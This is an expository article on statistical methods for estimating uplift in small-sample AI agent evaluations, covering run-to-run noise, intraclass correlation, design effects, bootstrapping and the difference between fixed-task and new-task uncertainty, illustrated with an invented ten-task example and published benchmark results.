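# Statistical methods for estimating uplift in small-sample agent evaluations

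## What an uplift estimate is and why it is noisy

An uplift estimate measures how much better an AI agent performs with some change than without it, on the same set of tasks. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. The change may be a newer model, an extra tool, a folder of written instructions, or a different scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). Developers use these estimates to decide what to release, and researchers use them to argue that a method works. But many agent evaluations contain only a few dozen tasks, and the same agent often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. Some or all of a measured gain may therefore be luck, and the estimate is of little use without some indication of how much of the gain luck could explain.

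The word "uplift" also names trials in which people attempt something with and without help from an AI system, which are a separate subject.

### A coding agent with and without a skill package

A skill package is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that a coding agent can open while it works, without any change to the model itself. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether such packages help, using a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring). Agents attempted 87 tasks with and without the packages, with a target of three attempts per task in each condition. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the share of successful attempts rose from 33.9% without the packages to 50.5% with them, an uplift of 16.6 percentage points.

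A *task* is one problem, along with the environment the agent works in and the grader that checks the result. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task, which Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a "trial". The *arms* are the two configurations being compared, a baseline arm without the change being tested and a treatment arm with it. The *pass rate* on a task is the share of its runs that pass. The *task difference* is the treatment pass rate minus the baseline pass rate on that task. The *uplift* is the average of the task differences over all tasks.

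For example, an agent that passes a task in 1 of 5 baseline runs and 4 of 5 treatment runs has a task difference of +60 points. If the grader gives partial credit, the mean score replaces the pass rate. Partial scores were rare in the public SkillsBench runs that Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, where 95% of runs scored exactly 0 or 1.

Both arms attempt the same tasks because tasks differ so much in difficulty. If the treatment arm happened to get easier tasks, its score would rise even if the package had no effect.

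### The ten-task example

The data below are invented. A coding agent attempts ten tasks five times without a skill package and five times with it.

| Task | Baseline passes (of 5) | Treatment passes (of 5) | Task difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | +60 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 4 | +60 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 5 | +60 |
| G | 3 | 4 | +20 |
| H | 4 | 5 | +20 |
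| I | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| J | 5 | 4 | −20 |
| All | 23 of 50 (46%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | +20 |

The +20 estimate is noisy, and if the same team repeated the exercise next week, it might get +20 again, or +5. Five tasks improve with the package and only one gets worse, but nearly all of the gain comes from tasks B, D and F. The other seven average just under +3 points. The changes on G, H and J each come from a single run. The agent passed task J in every baseline run, so its score on that task could only stay level or fall. It failed task A in all ten runs, so that task may be too hard for this agent or may be faulty. Anthropic warns that when a strong model never passes a task in many runs, the task is usually broken.

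### Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

Some of the chance comes from how a language model writes. It produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one using a pseudo-random number, so two runs from identical instructions soon differ by a word. In a chatbot, this might only change the wording of the answer. But an agent acts on what it writes, so a different word can become a different search command, which returns different files, and every later step builds on those. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe this amplification in *The Token Not Taken* and distinguish it from variation that comes from other sources, such as the server's arithmetic or the websites and databases the agent consults.

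Runs still differ when the random draw is switched off by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always take the most probable token. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding can change with the hardware and the order of operations, so a tiny discrepancy can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this instability by testing models without any random draw under 12 runtime configurations, and they point out that users often have no control over the hardware. Commercial services also process requests from many customers in batches. Simon Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that nearly all such services can answer the same request differently mainly because server load,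 and with it batch size, varies unpredictably.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one model twice at temperature zero on the same task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source software projects. The task was to make a small addition to the web framework Django so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a long list. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to a single file, put the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and passed. The difference in wording plausibly led to the failure, though one pair of runs is not enough to prove it. In the same study, scores for the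 whole benchmark differed by several points between repeated runs with the same setup.

Other causes have little to do with the model. A web page may change between runs, or a slow outside service may cause the agent to reach its time limit. The agent can also run out of memory, because it usually works inside a container, an isolated software environment with a fixed memory allowance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared runs of the same model on the same tasks under different memory and processor limits. The rate of infrastructure errors was 5.8% when the system killed every container that exceeded its allowance, even briefly, and 0.5% when there was no cap. The paper also reports that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model service, though this was an informal observation. When a language model does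 the grading, it adds some randomness too.

When such influences affect both arms equally, they make the estimate noisier, and more runs will average much of the noise out. But if a team runs the baseline on Monday and the treatment on Thursday, or gives one arm more memory, the difference between the set-ups biases the uplift estimate, and repeating the runs in the same way will not remove that bias. The team can easily guard against this by alternating between the arms over the same period, with the same settings.

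### Why agent evaluations are small

More tasks and more runs would help with most of this, but both are expensive. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, allows an agent eight hours per task. The Terminal-Bench maintainers report that Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens for its leaderboard entry, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. This version has 66 tasks, down from 74 in the previous one, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

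Somebody also has to build each task. Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script, which all have to work together. For SkillsBench, Li, Liu and colleagues received 400 submissions from 142 contributors and kept 87 after automatic checks and human review. Finished tasks need upkeep too. The update to Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because the latest models solved them every time.

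In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) test agents on simulated email, calendars and documents, switching skill packages on and off much as in the ten-task example. Even with 5 runs per task in each condition, which they call a "cost-aware choice", the benchmark's 44 tasks and 33 conditions required more than 7,000 runs.

A team testing its own product may have even fewer tasks. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large, obvious effects. A set that size is reasonable for detecting a 40-point change in the pass rate but too small for a 5-point change, and Anthropic adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets.

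### Standard errors, p-values and the bootstrap

Imagine repeating a whole evaluation a thousand times under the same conditions. The uplift would come out somewhat different each time. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of those results, or roughly how far a typical one lies from their average. Nobody repeats an evaluation a thousand times, so analysts estimate the standard error from the data of a single one. (Whether the imagined repetitions use the same tasks or fresh ones affects the answer.)

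For a pass rate *p* from *n* independent runs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If an agent's true pass rate on a task is 50%, five runs give a standard error of √(0.25/5) = 0.22, or 22 points. Twenty runs give 11 points, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The difference between two arms on a task includes the sampling error of both. With five runs in each arm and a true pass rate of 50% in both, its standard error is about 32 points. A difference of +20 points on a single task is therefore almost no evidence of uplift, and even +60 points is less than two standard errors from zero.

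A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated from its standard error. The usual method, described in Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), extends the range 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. An uplift of 12 points with a standard error of 5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22 points. Over many evaluations, about 95 in 100 intervals computed this way should contain the true value. That holds when the estimate averages many observations, and Anthropic's post is written for evaluations with hundreds or thousands of questions. With ten tasks, the same method tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

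The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change has no effect. Task F, for example, went from 2 passes in 5 to 5 in 5. If the package makes no difference to this task, all ten runs were attempts under equivalent conditions, and only luck put all 3 failures in the baseline arm. There are 120 ways to place 3 failures among ten runs. Ten of them put every failure in the baseline arm and another ten put every failure in the treatment arm, so luck alone would produce a gap of 60 percentage points, in one direction or the other, in 20 cases out of 120. The p-value is therefore 0.17. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.17 does not mean that there is a 17% chance that the package is useless, because that probability also depends on how often packages of this kind work.

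Li, Liu and colleagues reported that agents did worse with skill packages on 13 of 87 tasks, and other researchers began to cite such losses as a reason to drop packages. To test whether chance could explain the losses, Zhang and Long pooled each task's results over many agents and shuffled the labels "with" and "without" among the runs. In their slightly different snapshot of the data, 17 tasks showed a loss, and the smallest p-value among them was 0.15. With three runs per arm, one chance failure with the package on a task that the agent otherwise always passes appears as a loss of 33 percentage points.

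The packages may still be harmful, because an evaluation can be too small to detect real harm. *Power* is the probability that an evaluation gives a significant result when the true effect has a given size, and designers usually aim for 80%. Zhang and Long roughly calculate that, even with 18 agents pooled, three runs per arm reach 80% power on a single task only for losses above about 24 points. An evaluation of that size would usually miss a 10-point loss on a task.

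The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. In the ten-task example, a computer draws ten tasks at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks come up more than once and others not at all. One sample might be A, B, B, D, E, F, G, H, J, J, with an uplift of +24; another might be A, A, C, E, F, G, H, I, I, J, with an uplift of +8. The computer draws thousands of such samples, and the spread of their uplifts estimates the spread that real repetitions with new tasks would show. Li, Choe and colleagues calculated the intervals for their benchmark this way. Each drawn task keeps all its runs in both arms, because runs of one task are not separate pieces of evidence about tasks in general. Task I, for example, passed ten times out of ten, and the tenth pass added very little to the first few.

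## How repeated runs of one task depend on each other

Suppose an agent always passes five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five. Running each task five times produces 50 results, but the last four runs of each task only repeat the first. If the agent instead had a 50% chance of passing each task on every run, the 50 results would be as informative as 50 coin tosses.

Real evaluations fall between these two cases. In the baseline arm of the ten-task example, the agent failed tasks A and B every time, passed I and J every time, and had mixed results on the other six. Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so if one run passes, another is more likely to pass, even though the runs do not influence each other. To get 50 independent observations about tasks in general, the team would need to run 50 different tasks once each.

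### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is the share of the total variance in run scores that lies between tasks. The agent that always passes five tasks and always fails the other five has an ICC of 1, and the agent that has a 50% chance of passing each run has an ICC of 0. The ICC is usually calculated with a one-way analysis of variance, which starts from two quantities called mean squares.

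The within-task mean square measures how far single runs lie from their own task's pass rate. The agent passed task C in one of five baseline runs, a pass rate of 0.2. The pass lies 0.8 above that rate and each failure 0.2 below it, so the squared deviations add up to 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80. Across all ten tasks, they add up to 6.0. Dividing by 40 degrees of freedom (four per task, because estimating the pass rate uses one of the five) gives a mean square of 0.15.

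The between-task mean square measures how much the pass rates differ across tasks. It equals the variance of the ten baseline pass rates, 0.143, multiplied by the five runs per task, which gives 0.713. The multiplication puts it on the same scale as the within-task mean square, because an average of five runs has a fifth of the variance of a single run. If all ten tasks were equally hard, the two mean squares would be about equal.

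With *K* runs per task, the formula is

ICC = (between − within) / (between + (*K* − 1) × within)

and for the baseline arm it gives (0.713 − 0.15) / (0.713 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.43. The subtraction is needed because pass rates from five runs differ by luck even when the tasks are equally hard. Without it, the raw variance of the pass rates would stand in for the variance between tasks, and the ICC would come out at 0.49.

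Ten tasks are too few to estimate the ICC precisely. The standard confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.76, and it is only approximate for pass-or-fail scores.

### The design effect

The variance of an average score over *N* tasks with *K* runs each has two parts, the variance between tasks divided by *N* and the variance within tasks divided by *N* × *K*. Written in terms of the total variance of a single run, this becomes

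variance of the average = (total variance / *NK*) × (1 + (*K* − 1) × ICC)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance that *NK* independent runs would give. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which dependence multiplies that variance. For the baseline arm it is 1 + 4 × 0.43, or about 2.7, so the 50 runs provide as much information as about 18 independent ones.

If a team pools the runs, the standard error of the 46% pass rate is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50), or 7.0 points. With tasks as the unit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the ten pass rates divided by √10, or 11.9 points. When every task has the same number of runs, the team can average each task's runs and treat the ten averages as the data, without calculating the ICC. The ICC is more useful for understanding where the noise comes from and for planning the runs.

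The correlation between runs of the same task also limits how much repetition can help. Ten tasks with an ICC of 0.43 never provide more information than about 23 independent runs (10 / 0.43), however many times each task is repeated, and the standard error of the baseline pass rate never falls below 10.6 points.

### ICCs measured on real agents

In a pilot for the CLAWSBENCH benchmark, Li and colleagues ran one agent 30 times on each of 40 tasks and found an ICC of 0.48, close to that in the invented example. At 30 runs per task, this implies a design effect of about 15, so the pilot's 1,200 runs gave about as much information as 80 independent runs. At the same ICC, the main experiment's 220 runs per condition (five per task) are equivalent to about 75 independent runs. The pilot used more than five times as many runs to estimate performance on tasks in general with nearly the same precision,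 but its purpose was to find out how many repeats the benchmark needed.

Task pass rates in this benchmark tend towards the extremes, which raises the ICC. In the best condition, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 22 of the 44 tasks in at least 60% of its runs, passed six in some runs but fewer than 60%, and never passed the other 16.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC with far more repetition, mostly 64 runs per question. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which require reasoning, calculation and tool use. They also tested eight agents and models on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. A run that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so some of the variation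 between runs may come from slow services.

With 64 runs per question, treating the runs as independent greatly understates the uncertainty. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly over 1,664 runs on the 26 hardest GAIA questions. The first standard-error formula in the paper treats all runs as independent and would give a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. The reported interval is ±16 points, which matches a calculation from the 26 question averages. With an ICC of 0.63, the design effect is about 41, so the 1,664 runs give about as much information as 41 independent ones.

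The paper also recommends 8 to 16 runs for a stable ICC on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones, because the ICC fell as the number of runs increased. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean. But their formula for the variance between questions doesn't subtract run noise. That omission alone would produce a fall from about 0.48 to 0.30, so the recommendation probably has more to do with the formula than with how the agents behave.

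Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, calculated a different kind of ICC, the share of variance that lies between configurations on the same task. They ran a coding agent five times on each of four scientific tasks under each of 432 configurations, which differed in the model, the time limit, the information in the instructions and two other settings. This ICC cannot be used in the design effect for a set of tasks, but it does show how much of the variance comes from repeating a task under the same configuration.

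Across three of the tasks combined, the ICC was 39% for all completed runs. Excluding runs that scored little or no better than a trivial answer raised it to 46%, so more than half of the variance was run noise either way. On some individual tasks, the exclusion lowered the ICC instead, from 46% to 35% on an RNA-folding task and from 29% to 7% on an astronomy quiz. Failed attempts are part of the difference between good and bad configurations, so excluding them can remove real differences along with the noise. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the variance estimate, and they report both versions. In an uplift evaluation, it is safer to count a failed attempt as a failure in whichever arm it occurred.

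### Whether a higher ICC means a more trustworthy agent

Mustahsan and colleagues go further and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. They take their scale from clinical measurement, where an ICC above 0.75 indicates good reliability. There, a high ICC means that a test can distinguish between patients despite measurement error. In an agent evaluation, tasks take the place of patients, so a high ICC means that a single run can distinguish the agent's easy tasks from its hard ones. The ICC therefore depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the agent.

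If an agent passes each of ten hard tasks 10% of the time, the variance between its runs of one task is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, there is no variance between tasks, and the ICC is 0. If five of those tasks are replaced with easy ones that the agent passes 90% of the time, the variance between runs of one task is still 0.09, but the ICC rises to 0.64. The ICC rises only because the tasks now differ in difficulty, since the agent is no more consistent than before.

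The same thing happens in the GAIA results. The last column here comes from the published ICCs and the published variances between questions.

| GAIA questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between questions | Variance between runs of one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| Level 1 (53) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.185 | 0.054 |
| Level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
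| Level 2 (86) | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| Level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| Level 3 (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.160 | 0.094 |

GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o at every level, but its run noise was clearly lower only at Level 1. At Level 3, where Mustahsan and colleagues see the most striking improvement in consistency, GPT-5's run noise was more than double GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed nearly all of the Level 3 questions nearly every time, so its results varied little between runs. GPT-5 could answer some of them and not others, which increased the variance between questions and so raised its ICC.

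The paper also proposes using the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with equal accuracy on the same tasks, which does work. For pass-or-fail scores, the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task add up to accuracy × (1 − accuracy). So if two agents have the same accuracy, the one with the higher ICC must have less run noise. This argument fails when accuracy changes, and uplift evaluations look for a gain in accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a low ICC can mean the tasks vary too little in difficulty.

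GPT-5's gain at Level 3 is convincing because it is large (38 points) and the two agents' intervals (1% to 12% and 28% to 60%) are far apart.

Wiedmann and colleagues subtract each task's average score before combining tasks, because differences between tasks would otherwise count as differences between configurations and inflate the ICC.

Li and colleagues justified five runs per task with a check that has a related limit. They split the pilot's runs of each task into random halves and correlated the two sets of task scores. With halves of five runs, they estimated a reliability of 0.93 for task success. But a high correlation mainly requires tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and an ICC of 0.48 already implies a reliability of about 0.90 for an average of ten runs. The average score still changed by more than 0.3 on 6 of the 40 tasks between the pilot and the matching condition of the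 main experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for single tasks are noisy at five runs, and they rely on averages over whole conditions.

### Other things that runs share

Tasks can also depend on each other. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tests whether retraining has changed a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to accept being stopped. For two of these tendencies, he uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, and treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent units. Likewise, if several tasks in an agent benchmark come from one template, the unit should be the whole family of tasks.

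All the runs may also share a prompt and a judge (a language model that grades them). In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that account for the choice of prompt and judge. In his analysis of 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models made up 44% of the variance, while noise from repeated calls contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average score.

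Using the same judge for every item creates a separate problem from dependence between runs of one task, and the correction for tasks does not fix it. A lenient judge is lenient on every item, so adding items does not average the leniency out. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored the prompt and the judge missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. Leniency that applies equally to both arms drops out of an uplift estimate, but a judge that prefers the style of answer in one arm would still bias it. Many coding benchmarks avoid this risk by grading with automatic tests.

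### The variance of a task difference

Task difficulty drops out of the difference between two arms in much the same way. Task A is hard with or without the skill package and task I is easy with or without it, so both have a task difference of zero. Two sources of variation remain:

variance of task differences = true variation of uplift between tasks + run noise / *K*

The run noise here is the sum of the within-task mean squares of the two arms, 0.15 for the baseline and 0.14 for the treatment. Dividing that sum by the five runs gives 0.058. The variance of the ten task differences is 0.0889, which leaves about 0.031 for true variation in uplift between tasks. Run noise therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the last column of the example's table.

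The remaining variance of 0.031 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 points, which would mean that the package helps some tasks much more than others. But this figure is uncertain, because even if the package helped every task equally, run noise alone would produce a variance of 0.0889 or more about 15% of the time.

The table below compares three standard errors, in percentage points. The last column shows the value the standard error would approach as the number of runs per task grows, with the number of tasks fixed, if these estimates are right.

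| Quantity | Runs pooled | Tasks as the unit | Tasks as the unit, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline pass rate (46%) | 7.0 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| Treatment pass rate (66%) | 6.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Uplift (+20) | 9.7 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

Pooling all 100 runs gives almost the right standard error for the uplift, because two mistakes nearly cancel. Pooling leaves out the dependence between runs of one task, which makes the standard error too small, and the fact that both arms attempted the same tasks, which makes it too large. These mistakes will not cancel in general. With 20 runs per arm and the same pass rates, pooling would give 4.9 points, while the correct figure would be about 6.7.

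The table also shows that extra runs improve the precision of an uplift estimate more than that of a single pass rate. Unlimited runs would cut the standard error of the uplift by about 40%, but that of the baseline by only about 10%. The design effect of 2.7 applies to the baseline pass rate, and using it for the uplift would overstate the uncertainty.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested whether this holds on real benchmarks by comparing many pairs of models. He separates run noise, which he calls "prediction noise", from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. When two models each answered the same questions once, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The ratio was about a sixth for two models trained from the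 same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, and it is about a third in the ten-task example.

On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for a statistically significant result if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. According to Wang, a paired analysis that averages over many runs lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

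These ratios may not carry over to every uplift evaluation. Two versions of a model from the same starting point probably succeed and fail on much the same tasks. By contrast, a skill package with instructions for one kind of problem could change results greatly on a few tasks and barely affect the rest. In that case, true variation between tasks would be a larger part of the total variation, and extra runs of each task would help less.

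Wang's rule of thumb for published comparisons with one run per task is that the standard error of the difference is roughly that of a single score. For two agents near 50% on 500 tasks, that standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points is not significant.

Repeating a benchmark does not reveal data noise, because every repetition uses the same tasks. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model would lead by exactly two in every run, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the result.

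This limits the conclusions we can draw from the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Within a combination, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The largest gap, from 60.6% to 66.6%, occurred at temperature zero. For one pairing of model and scaffold, the standard deviation between scores rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points when they lowered the temperature to zero.

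From these standard deviations, which had a median of 1.5 points, they calculated how many runs each agent needs for 80% power at the usual 0.05 significance level. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36. With ten tasks of the same kind, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to about 10.6, close to the standard deviation of 12.2 points between single passes through the baseline arm of the ten-task example. A team with ten tasks would therefore need far more runs than the published table lists.

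The calculation also accounts only for noise between runs. With thirty-six runs per agent, an evaluator could establish that one agent is a point better than another on those 500 software issues. Whether it would also be better on a different 500 depends on how much the uplift varies from task to task, and more runs of the same issues do not reduce that variation.

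## Whether the result is about these tasks or new ones

The ten-task example shows an uplift of +20 points. A team might want to know whether the skill package helps on tasks A to J in particular (the *fixed-task question*) or whether it would help on other tasks of the same kind, with A to J as a sample of them (the *new-task question*). The estimate is +20 for both questions, but its uncertainty differs.

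Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for the scores of single models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear which they mean, according to NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*. An uplift is a difference between two accuracies, so it has the same ambiguity.

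### Two standard errors from the same data

When the question is about these ten tasks only, hypothetical repeats of the evaluation would all use the same tasks, so run noise is the only source of error. The run-noise variances of the two arms add up to 0.29 for a single run of each. With five runs per arm on each of the ten tasks, the standard error is √(0.29 / (5 × 10)), or 7.6 points.

When the question is about new tasks, each repetition also uses ten new tasks, and the package would by chance suit some sets better than others. The standard error is then the 9.4 points calculated earlier with tasks as the unit.

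The estimate therefore lies 2.6 standard errors above zero for tasks A to J and 2.1 for tasks of this kind in general. More runs would widen the gap between these two figures. With 20 runs per arm and the same variances, the standard errors would be 3.8 and 6.7 points, so a gain of 10 points would be significant for these ten tasks but not for new ones. NIST notes that two models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

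In a middle case, a team may run a random subset of a benchmark to save money and use it to estimate the result for the whole. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) analyses such subsets, for which the sampling error falls to zero once the subset includes every item. If the ten tasks were a random half of a 20-task benchmark, the variance due to the choice of tasks would halve, and the standard error for the uplift on all 20 would be 8.6 points. For a benchmark of 40 tasks, it would be 9.0 points.

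### When each question is the right one

A regression suite is a set of tasks that a team reruns after every change to check that the agent can still do what it did before. The team cares about those particular tasks, so the fixed-task question is the right one. It is also the right question for a company that uses an agent for ten recurring jobs and has put all ten into its evaluation. Wang adds the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. He also mentions important open problems in mathematics, where nobody would object to the sample size if a model solved just one.

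A claim that a package makes a model better at coding goes beyond the tasks in the evaluation, so it needs the new-task standard error. Most published comparisons make this kind of claim, because readers want to know whether a method will work on their own problems. Wang considers the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper incorrect because they reflect only the variation between runs of the same tasks.

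The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, states more explicitly which tasks its result covers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, and limits the claim to tasks similar to those in its test suite. It calculates intervals by resampling both tasks and runs. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI warns that a bigger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

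One data set can support conclusions about the tasks tested and about new ones. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a textbook example from educational measurement in which two investigators generalise differently from the same variance components.

### Whether benchmark tasks are a sample of anything

The new-task standard error assumes that the tasks are a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the paper behind Anthropic's post on statistics, assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

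Few benchmarks are built that way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that used nothing else. 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% relied on it partly. One could therefore object that the larger standard error describes sampling from a population that doesn't exist, and that evaluators should report only the uncertainty about the tasks they ran.

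But readers will generalise from the result anyway. If they use the fixed-task interval to do so, they assume that the package would help every other set of tasks exactly as much as this one. The new-task interval requires the more plausible assumption that another set of tasks built by the same rules would vary about as much as these do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that the strict conditions for generalising from test items are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough for a particular inference.

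The assumption can still make the new-task standard error too large or too small. Bean and colleagues found that 55.2% of benchmarks include items chosen deliberately from a defined range of tasks. Two teams choosing tasks this way from the same range would probably get more similar results than two teams sampling at random, so the standard error may be somewhat too large. But if every task comes from the same two or three code repositories, the tasks may be far more alike than those a user has, and the standard error will be too small for that user.

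Even a perfect random sample supports claims only about the population it came from. Reynolds argues that a result can be good evidence about further items from the same template but poor evidence about open-ended professional work. More items from the template may not help, because an agent could pass them with either a general skill or a knack for that template. Testing on a new family of templates would be more informative. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, likewise treats inferring "has strong reasoning ability" from "passed 430 of 500 questions" as a larger leap than predicting performance on more questions drawn in the same way. The standard error of 9.4 points therefore applies only to tasks built like A to J, and broader claims about the package require tests on other kinds of tasks.

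### One task with ten attempts

Some tasks are so large that an evaluation has only one or two of them. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to complete, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) finished it in 6 of 10. With the newer checkpoint as the treatment arm, the uplift is +30 percentage points.

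Fisher's exact test, the calculation used earlier for task F, also works here. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 attempts succeed, and 62,120 of them put six or more successes in one group of ten, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. If the older checkpoint still succeeded 3 times in 10, the newer one would have needed 9 in 10 for a p-value below 0.05, because 8 in 10 gives 0.07.

These counts are weak evidence of a gain even on this one network, though other evidence suggests the newer checkpoint is better. It finished AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never finished it. Epoch AI also describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger, but its evidence includes AISI's tests.

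These data cannot show whether the gain would hold on new tasks, because a single task gives no information about how much the gain varies from task to task. The formula for that variance divides by the number of tasks minus one, which is zero here. AISI leaves both networks out of its estimates of task length because it has only two. But one success is enough to show that the model can finish this network under the test conditions.

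### Tasks that come in families

Tasks from one template or repository are not independent, much like Kaplan's reworded questions, because a package with the right tip for one of them will probably help with the rest. If the claim is about new repositories or templates, the independent unit is the family of tasks that share one. If the team only cares about new issues in the same three repositories, those repositories are fixed and the issues within them are the sample.

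When the family is the unit, Miller adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them:

standard error = √(sum over families of (total deviation of the family)²) / number of tasks

A deviation is a task difference minus the uplift. If the tasks in a family all deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up to a large total and the standard error grows. Miller measured this effect on the scores of real models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that allows for families was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

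Suppose that tasks B, D and F in the ten-task example came from one template. Each deviates by +40 points, so the family's deviations sum to +120. The formula gives a standard error of 13.3 points, or 14.2 with the usual correction for a small number of families, compared with 9.4 if all ten tasks are treated as independent. With the corrected figure, the uplift of +20 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and nearly all of it comes from a single template. The team should define families by how the tasks were built, before it sees any results, because grouping tasks by their results could make the standard error much larger or smaller.

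### Equal weight for tasks, families or runs

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) uses the statistical term *estimand* for the exact quantity an evaluation estimates. The estimand depends on the population, how the data come from it, the metric and the method of averaging. For example, if B, D and F are one family and all eight families count equally, the uplift falls from +20 to +10, because the template with the 60-point gain counts once instead of three times.

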